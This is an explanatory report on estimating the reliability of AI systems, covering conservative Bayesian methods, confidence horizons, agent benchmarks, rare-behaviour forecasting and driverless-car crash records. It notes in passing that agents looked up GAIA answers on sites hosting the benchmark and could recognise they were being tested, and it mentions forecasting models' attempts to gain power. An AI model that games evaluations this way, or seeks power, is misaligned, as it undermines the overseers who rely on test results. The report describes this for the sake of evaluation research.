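Bayesian inference can use earlier evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each possible failure rate is. Few people can justify that much detail, so people tend to choose a mathematically convenient distribution, which adds assumptions nobody has defended. When the record contains few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

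In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and accepts the most pessimistic result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the same question about road deaths. In its example, the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the human rate, perhaps because the car has a simple emergency braking system that engineers have checked thoroughly. The assessor wants to become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

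The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one-hundredth of the human rate, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because among unacceptable cars those are the likeliest to produce a clean record. The odds that the car is acceptable therefore start at 9 to 1, and they have to reach 19 to 1. Every clean mile improves them slightly, since the better car is a little more likely to complete it, and the distance needed is

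$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.09 \times 10^{-8} - 1.09 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}.$$

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles, and the reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million by the same formula, so the RAND figure is roughly right for someone who thinks the car is as likely as not to be a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method also can't support a claim that the death rate is below one-hundredth of the human rate, however many miles the car drives without a death, because the assessor never stated any belief about such rates.

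A death in the record raises the mileage required far more here than under the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could do better than one death in $10^{15}$ miles, since even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical breakdown. The most pessimistic prior after a death puts the 90% at that rate, because a nearly perfect car is very unlikely to have killed anyone. By their formula, the assessor would then need about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. That total depends heavily on the assumed best possible rate, which is hard to determine.

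The most pessimistic prior depends on the evidence, as this example shows, and also on the question. Zhao and colleagues warned that a prior chosen as the worst case for one question can give over-optimistic answers to another.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) have since found another way for a cautious calculation to go wrong. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, they considered a monitor in a driverless car that either allows each planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). Many records would list both simply as failures.

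As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether an assessor can tell one type of failure from another. After one failure, it can matter a great deal. In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knew only that it had failed needed roughly ten billion further correct decisions to regain the earlier level of confidence, while one who knew the type of failure needed about ten trillion.

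Knowing the type of failure makes the assessor much more doubtful because a pessimist can suppose that a good monitor gives an occasional false alarm but practically never misses a danger. On that assumption, a failure of unknown type is compatible with a good monitor because it could be a false alarm, but a known miss suggests that the monitor was bad all along and had been lucky. If the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor sometimes makes both kinds of mistake, a single failure of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it.

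When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Recording the type in the first place is better, so the coding company's log should show whether a serious failure destroyed data, exposed a password or broke the product.

They also examined what happens when the assessor has any doubt that failures are independent. The confidence that a clean record guarantees then rises at first, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. Because conditions can persist, a system with an unacceptable failure rate may still run for a very long time without failing. A coding agent that has been given only routine edits for six months could be such a system. The ordinary calculation, which assumes independence, remains a good guide for longer when the doubt is smaller.

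### The confidence horizon

An operator can decide whether to expand by knowing how likely the system is to get through the next period of use without a failure, even if the failure rate is unknown. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) built a method around this probability in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, using driverless vehicles as their example. They use "mishap" for the event the operator wants to avoid, such as an accident that the self-driving system causes.

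The method requires one prior belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. A system without such a fault will never have a mishap, so before the system has run, the chance that it will ever have one is at most $1-P$. A record without mishaps lowers the risk for a limited period ahead.

To find the worst case, suppose that a faulty system had a chance $x$ of getting through the past record without a mishap. Its chance of also getting through $k$ times as much future operation is $x^{k+1}$, so the chance that it survives the past and then has a mishap is $x - x^{k+1}$. Bayes' theorem divides the probability of that outcome by the probability of a clean past, which a system without dangerous faults was certain to have:

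$$\text{Probability of a mishap} = \frac{(1-P)(x - x^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)x}.$$

Nobody knows $x$, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result largest. Say that the company is 90% sure its agent has no dangerous fault, has seen 1,000 changes without a mishap, and wants to know about the next 5,000. Here $P$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 5. The result depends on how often the possible fault would cause a mishap:

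| Changes per mishap, on average | Chance of 1,000 changes without a mishap | Chance of a mishap in the next 5,000, given the clean record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 2,700 | 69% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.5% |

As in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on reliability growth, the worst case is a fault of intermediate size. The worst value of $x$ is about 0.69, which gives a mishap probability of 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.11) / (0.9 + 0.069), or 6%. Spreading the 10% doubt over several fault sizes cannot make the result worse. The company can therefore be at least 94% confident of 5,000 changes without a mishap.

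Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that a record supports the confidence horizon. It is $k$ times the past operation, and $k$ depends on $P$ and on the confidence the operator requires. Some rows from their table give the $P$ needed in each case:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation ($k$) | $P$ needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
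| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose an operator has seen 1,000 changes without a failure and wants 95% confidence that the next batch will also be free of failures. If the operator started with even odds that the system had a dangerous fault, that batch can be 200 changes. If $P$, the initial probability that the system had no such fault, was 0.82, it can be 1,000 changes, and if $P$ was 0.92, it can be 5,000. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of near ignorance, it can be 53.

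### Growing without outrunning the record

If a fleet stays the same size, the horizon is the same multiple of past operation whether measured in months or miles. With $k$ at 5, one year without failures supports the next five years, and five years without failures support the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner because it drives more each month.

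Consider a factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate, all of them driven equally. After a time $t$ the number of vehicles is proportional to $t$, so the total distance driven is proportional to $t^2$. The horizon ends when the total has reached $k+1$ times its present value, and this happens when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{k+1}$. The horizon in calendar time is therefore

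$$t_{\text{horizon}} = \left(\sqrt{k+1} - 1\right) t.$$

With $k$ at 5, a year without failures supports five more years of operation if the fleet stays the same size, but only 1.45 if it grows at a constant production rate, whatever that rate is. If the production rate jumps, the horizon falls at once. For example, after five years of steady growth the horizon is 7.2 years, and opening a second identical factory would cut it to 5.8.

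Bishop and colleagues worked through an example of a fleet of special-purpose vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With $P$ at 0.92 and 95% confidence, $k$ is about 5, so the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If ten new vehicles then enter service every month, the fleet has 15 vehicles in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth. Those ten months use up exactly 600 vehicle-months, so the horizon drops from ten years to ten months.

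If ten months is too short to notice problems and react, the operator can expand in stages. In the second version of the example, production starts at three vehicles a month and rises to ten only after a year. The horizon reaches its minimum of 15.4 months about halfway through that first year, when much of the period ahead falls after the planned increase.

Software can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose the total number of tasks an agent has done doubles every month. With $k$ at 5, the horizon ends when that total has grown sixfold, which takes 2.6 months. Even after one or two years without a mishap, the horizon will still be 2.6 months, because the growth cancels the benefit of the longer record, so a vendor that wants a longer horizon has to slow the growth.

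The same arithmetic can set the pace of expansion from the start. In another of their examples, the assessor is 80% confident in a test car and requires 90% confidence of no mishap at each stage, which gives a $k$ of 3. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months, the horizon is another 39, enough to run the nine cars for 4.3 more months. Each stage carries up to a 10% risk of a mishap, but the total risk over any number of stages, as judged at the start, is at most about 20%, the probability that the car was not safe enough to begin with.

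### Conditions and limits

It is hard to justify a high probability that a complex system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues did not think such a claim was generally plausible for the control software of driverless vehicles, which relies heavily on machine learning. They thought it might be plausible for a simple safety monitor in a restricted place, such as one that brakes when a vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast. Similarly, the coding company could hardly make this claim about the language model, but might make it about a small program that blocks every command to the production database. The horizon would then cover only the mishaps that this program is meant to prevent.

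For the test car in the staged example, the assessor was 80% confident of an accident rate of one in 100 million kilometres, instead of zero. That rate can stand in for zero as long as the expected number of accidents is negligible. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, the chance of an accident at that rate is about 1%, which is small compared with the 10% that the assessor accepts. Over a longer period, the approximation stops being accurate and the exact worst case becomes too pessimistic. If the assessor had originally believed in a rate of one in 1,000, the method would still give that rate after a billion trials without a failure. The assessor would need further simulation or verification to support a lower rate.

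A single mishap invalidates the basic argument, because it proves that the system had a dangerous fault and reduces $P$ to zero. Bishop and colleagues considered this reasonable early in operation. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will have accidents eventually. At exactly the target rate, there is a 10% chance of at least one accident within ten million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. Their method cannot distinguish a safe car that was unlucky from a dangerous one that had been lucky until then, so an operator needs other statistics once accidents begin.

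The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, so using a record from before an update to judge the updated system requires a further argument. Similarly, a record of driving in summer cannot support a prediction about winter. This assumption is especially hard for small trials to meet, because a single test vehicle cannot visit all the places where a later fleet will drive.

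For long horizons, almost all of the confidence comes from $P$ rather than from the clean record. In the bottom row of the table, an operator who wants 95% confidence over 100 times the past operation must start with a $P$ of about 0.95. Developers have been wrongly confident in their own work before. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

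A developer could base $P$ on the record of earlier products built in the same way. For someone who starts from ignorance and sees $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next product will succeed as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 0.92, just enough for a $k$ of 5 at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the developer would need 57 successes out of 57. A product would count as a success only if it had no dangerous fault, which takes years of use to establish. The new product would also have to be similar to the old ones. A developer whose earlier agents have all had serious failures cannot use this argument and has to rely mainly on tests before release.

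## What laboratory tests predict about failures in use

Before a new agent has made any changes for the coding company, test results are the only direct evidence about it. They can help the company choose between agents, but they are much less useful for predicting how often the chosen agent will fail in the company's own work.

### Which parts of reliability have improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

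The researchers repeated each task to measure the agent's consistency. To test robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made some tool calls fail, then measured how much of its accuracy the agent kept. A language model checked transcripts of the agent's work for safety violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

They measured predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent has good calibration if its stated confidence matches its success rate on average. It has good discrimination if it is more confident about the tasks it got right than about the ones it got wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence can't help a manager decide which results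 to check.

Progress on these measures was uneven, as one can see from Princeton University's results pages for *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
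| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Calibration and safety improved a great deal, while consistency barely changed. But 26 tasks is a very small test. The accuracy and consistency figures match three runs of each task, although the paper describes five, and they imply that the three models had mixed results on seven, six and five tasks respectively. The difference from one model to the next is therefore a single task, which is too little to show whether consistency improved.

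Results were less encouraging on GAIA, a larger test. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on it than the models they replaced. Discrimination hardly improved, and for some recent models it got worse. The most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the questions were reworded. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so a company that interrupts an agent halfway through a run can't be sure what the agent has already done.

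Across both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but the overall reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of the reason is that an agent can score well on consistency by always failing. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy is as consistent as one with 79.2%. Another agent, with 25.7% accuracy, has an overall reliability score of 0.82. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a lower score, 0.79, although GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically count as gains in reliability. The score is useful alongside accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often an agent fails.

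GAIA also had flaws. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and that many had used the websites. Some file paths contained the benchmark's name, which could let a model recognise that it was being tested. The researchers fixed these problems before the runs that produced the published results.

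In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that consistency would stop mattering once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision, but they doubted that agents were on course to get there. They acknowledged that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

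### Why single-try accuracy is a poor guide to repeated use

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, most of them newer, on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four, and those in each group have the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

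The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The last column below shows the score each model would have had if every answer had the same independent risk of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries out of four | Right on all 16 tries in a group | All 16, if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
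| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 tries must be correct. The gap has to widen somewhat, because one wrong answer fails a group of 16. All the models still did much better than the last column shows, because their errors cluster on particular questions. This clustering is most extreme for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score hardly drops between one try and four. Nearly all its errors must therefore come from a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from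 questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Consistent failures are easier to manage only if someone can identify the tasks that cause them, and repeating a test won't reveal failures on tasks it leaves out. Among the 12 best models, in most groups where a model made any error, it got only one of the four questions wrong and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models answered that question wrong 78 times out of 108, and the other three together 11 times out of 324. A tester who had picked one of those three would have seen very few errors. For the coding company, ten slightly different versions of a database task are probably a better test than ten runs of the same one.

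The reliability of answers can also improve quickly. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of groups with at least one error in 16 tries fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. The share of groups that Claude Fable answered fully correctly rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. These gains are consistent with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, because Kelly and colleagues' measure rises whenever accuracy does, and because answering a single question reliably is easier than finishing a long task with tools. Even so, an operator who judges a new model by the reliability of last year's models may be too pessimistic.

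### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will almost certainly miss them, even if testers repeat it. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 failures per 1,000 queries, at 95% confidence. A popular model may answer a billion queries, so failures far rarer than that could still occur many times in use.

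Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each test query by measuring a probability instead of recording a pass or a fail. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so a developer can often calculate how likely a particular harmful output is without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues called the chance that a query leads to the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. This probability is negligible for most queries, so the danger comes from a few unusual ones, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones.

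To forecast how much worse, they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose a developer ranks 1,000 test queries by elicitation probability. The tenth highest value is roughly the level that one query in 100 exceeds, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. Write $p_n$ for the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

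$$-\log p_n \approx c\,n^{-a},$$

where $c$ and $a$ are constants that the developer estimates from the highest values in the sample. On a graph with suitable scales this is a straight line, which the developer extends to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Say that the tenth highest probability is one in 100 million and the highest is one in a million. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −8 to −6, so it shrinks to three-quarters of its size each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecasts are then:

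| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

The average over the 1,000 test queries gives an estimate of about two harmful answers per billion queries. The extended line gives about 30, because most of the risk comes from kinds of query too rare to be in the sample. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test with no failures and a tiny estimated average risk can still provide evidence that the risk in use is higher.

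Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. The forecasts could predict when undesirable behaviours would emerge, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. This is much further beyond the test than the rule of three allows, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond the data. The growth models showed that curves that fit the same past data can give very different forecasts. The test queries also have to be a fair sample of the later ones. If users discover a phrasing that produces the undesirable behaviour and pass it on, the worst queries will become common, and the forecast will be too low.

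### Concentrating tests on hard conditions

Engineers who cannot wait years for a product to fail often run it hotter or harder than normal, which is called accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues list ways to accelerate testing of AI systems. A tester can use the system more intensively, feed it corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs, or make its surroundings more difficult. The tester sees more failures per hour and can repair their causes before release.

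The coding company could do this by testing its agent heavily on database changes, which in the earlier example fail once in 20 attempts, while routine edits fail once in 1,000. A test of 1,000 typical changes would produce about two failures. If half the changes involved the database, the test would produce about 25, enough to study. That rate is far too high to use as a forecast, but the company can correct it by weighting the failure rate for each type of change by that type's share of real work, which gives about 2 per 1,000.

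This correction works only if the company knows what share of the agent's work each kind of change makes up, and if the test's database changes are as difficult as the real ones. The test also gives less information about routine edits, which make up 98% of the agent's work. Its 500 routine edits would probably include no failures, which would put an upper bound of 6 per 1,000 on their failure rate.

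For many materials, engineers know how much a given rise in temperature shortens a part's life, so they can use failures in a hot test to predict failures in normal use. No comparable rule exists for misleading prompts or broken tools. Humanity's First Exam is in effect an accelerated test too, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Its error rates therefore don't apply to easy questions in general. They also depend heavily on the mix of questions. Mistakes in recognizing what a picture showed accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the nine best models got 83% to 97% of text-only groups fully right but only 64% to 89% of groups with pictures. The text results are therefore more relevant to a company whose agent never looks at pictures.

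Test results also depend on the system's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its score on mathematical and symbolic groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual groups fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. An operator who turns down the reasoning to save money therefore can't rely on results from tests run at the higher setting.

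A stress test can also be milder than it appears. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, and most agents still scored near the maximum. But in the published code, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would face a lasting fault in about 2% of calls. The high scores are encouraging about occasional faults, but they are weak evidence of how agents would perform while an important service is down.

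Testers can combine accelerated tests with repairs to produce a growth curve. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi and colleagues (2025) subjected an image classifier to two kinds of adversarial attack, which alter pictures so that the classifier mislabels them. They retrained it repeatedly to restore its performance, treated each misclassification as a failure, and fitted software reliability models to the results. Models that included covariates, meaning measurements of the conditions in each round, tracked the errors more accurately than models that used only the number of failures and the amount of testing.

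An ordinary growth curve assumes steady conditions, but the classifier's error rate depended on both the attack and the retraining. A developer can use a model of these effects to compare ways of retraining, or to see whether the latest round still helped. The model cannot give a failure rate in use, because the experimenters chose how often attacks occurred, and a real attacker could invent a kind of attack beyond the two tested.

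### What an operator can assume on the first day

Tests are most dependable for comparing systems under the same conditions, since an unrealistic test often affects all of them similarly. But even the ranking may not hold for different work. Of the 15 models, GPT-5.5 ranked second for reliability on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA. The coding company should give the most weight to the benchmark most like its own repository, and little to an average over several benchmarks.

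A failure rate is harder to transfer, because the test and the job must share an operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents in general have no fixed profile, since they may encounter any website, tool or instruction, and they offer their own measures as a working substitute for a classical reliability figure. But a company with a narrow job can draw 1,000 changes at random from last year's log and have the new agent redo them in a copy of the system, where mistakes do no harm. If three fail seriously, the best estimate is 3 per 1,000, with a 95% upper bound of just under 8 per 1,000. This estimate holds as long as next year's work resembles last year's.

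The company can also check how well its earlier tests predicted failures in use. Suppose it ran the same kind of test on its last four agents, and each later failed in use at no more than ten times its test rate. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini gave for a series of successes, the chance that the fifth agent will also stay within that limit is 5/6, or about 83%. So if the new agent fails once per 1,000 changes in the test, the company can begin with 83% confidence that the real rate is at most 10 per 1,000. The company can use this as a prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, since it is based on evidence rather than the developer's optimism. It does not show that the agent has no dangerous fault, because a fault that destroys the database once in 100,000 changes would have had only a 1% chance of showing up in the test.

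## Field records of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of both an AI system's failures and the amount of driving in which they happened. California has run a testing programme since 2014 and requires companies to report disengagements and crashes. A disengagement happens when the car leaves autonomous mode, either because the technology fails or because the test driver thinks it unsafe to let the car continue. Companies must report a crash within ten days.

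Adding disengagements and crashes together would produce a misleading number. Suppose a company tells its test drivers to take over earlier. Disengagements rise from 100 to 200, and crashes fall from four to two. The combined count almost doubles, although the testing has become safer. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling the two without a model of how severe each event is. They also note that a disengagement depends on human judgement, so the count misses any dangerous driving that the test driver let pass. In the coding company's case, a disengagement is comparable to a change that the approver sends back, and a crash to damage that gets through.

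### Disengagements during testing

Since December 2017, California's reports have given the exact date of each disengagement and the monthly mileage of each car. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the first two years of these reports for four companies that tested heavily: Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled the rate of disengagements for car $i$ on day $t$ as

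$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the company's baseline rate of disengagements per thousand miles on that date. If the baseline falls, the cars are becoming more reliable. The baseline depends on the calendar date rather than on each car's own mileage, which makes sense if the cars share software. The researchers also tested whether some cars in a fleet were worse than others and found almost no evidence that they were.

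They tried three standard shapes for the baseline. The Musa-Okumoto curve puts no limit on the number of failures, while the Gompertz and Weibull curves level off at a finite number. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces. They compared the fits using AIC, a score that falls as a curve fits the data more closely and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Of the three standard curves, Gompertz did best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox.

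For Waymo, however, the three scores were within one point of each other, so two years of testing and 224 disengagements were not enough to tell whether the disengagements would ever level off. The spline scored better than the best standard curve by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so actual improvement was more irregular than in any of the growth models.

According to the fitted curves, Cruise's rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, and Waymo's from about 0.1 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars driving about ten miles a day.

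Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler method that a company could easily repeat. They used cleaned data from a public repository described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) and added up each company's disengagements and miles by month. They then estimated a slope $\beta$, the monthly change in the logarithm of disengagements per mile. The last two columns below show their slopes as yearly changes.

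| Company | Miles (millions) | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β (corrected standard error) | Change per year | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 2.71 | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 (0.016) | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 1.28 | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 (0.012) | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 0.19 | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 (0.042) | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 0.10 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 (0.023) | +10% | −36% to +89% |

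Cruise and Pony AI improved measurably per mile. Waymo's apparent improvement could be chance. Zoox's trend was flat, but it drove too little for that to mean much.

The standard errors needed correcting because the usual model assumes that failures occur independently, and Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that this model predicts. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied Waymo's standard error by the square root of two, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. Without the correction, Waymo's slope would have been almost two standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The extra variation could come from bad months in which failures clustered, or from changes in the fleet or its routes.

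Hong, Min and colleagues saw a decline at Waymo where Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. The published parameters of the Gompertz curve imply that Waymo's rate rose from about 0.076 per thousand miles in December 2017 to 0.094 the next July, then fell to 0.056 by November 2019. A single slope averages the rise and the fall, which may explain the different findings. Pan and colleagues concluded that it was more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress.

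A company can also improve quickly and still have a relatively high failure rate. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four companies over the two years. Pony AI improved fastest, but its rate was almost three times Waymo's. The statistical evidence of improvement was strongest for Cruise, which lost its permits to run driverless cars in California in 2023. The data don't include the car's speed or the type of road, so an apparent improvement might also come from easier driving.

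Companies still file these reports. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). But a driverless taxi has no test driver to take over, so evidence about commercial service has to come mainly from crashes.

### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

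By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas without a human driver. Its cars had about 180 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, so its cars had 82% fewer. The reduction was also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% for those that killed or seriously injured someone.

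The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo counts the vehicles in human crashes rather than the crashes, because its own record counts each Waymo vehicle that crashes and a human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

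Unreported crashes complicate the comparison with human drivers. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77 to include them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82% overall, and 49% instead of 65% in Los Angeles. The correction is a national estimate, so it may be too high or too low for a particular city. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

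The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the fall in injuries. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models. Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, which reduces injuries but cannot explain the similar fall in airbag crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. They also include the effect of remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, so they do not measure the software alone.

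The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, adjusted for unreported crashes by lowering the robotaxi count rather than raising the human one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only the robotaxi crashes that a person would probably have reported. The researchers started with the crash reports that all companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes. They then judged from the damage and injuries whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, a deployed airbag counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

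Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed this test. Waymo had 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the reduction would still be 36%. Many drivers also don't report crashes they should, to keep their insurance premiums down, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

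IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had ten, but companies do not have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does. Trends are also hard to read because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some very minor incidents in 2025, which alone could reduce the number of reports.

The two studies give quite different results by city:

| Area | Waymo's miles to June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes (approximate) | Per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate of the difference | IIHS's estimate for reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
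| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
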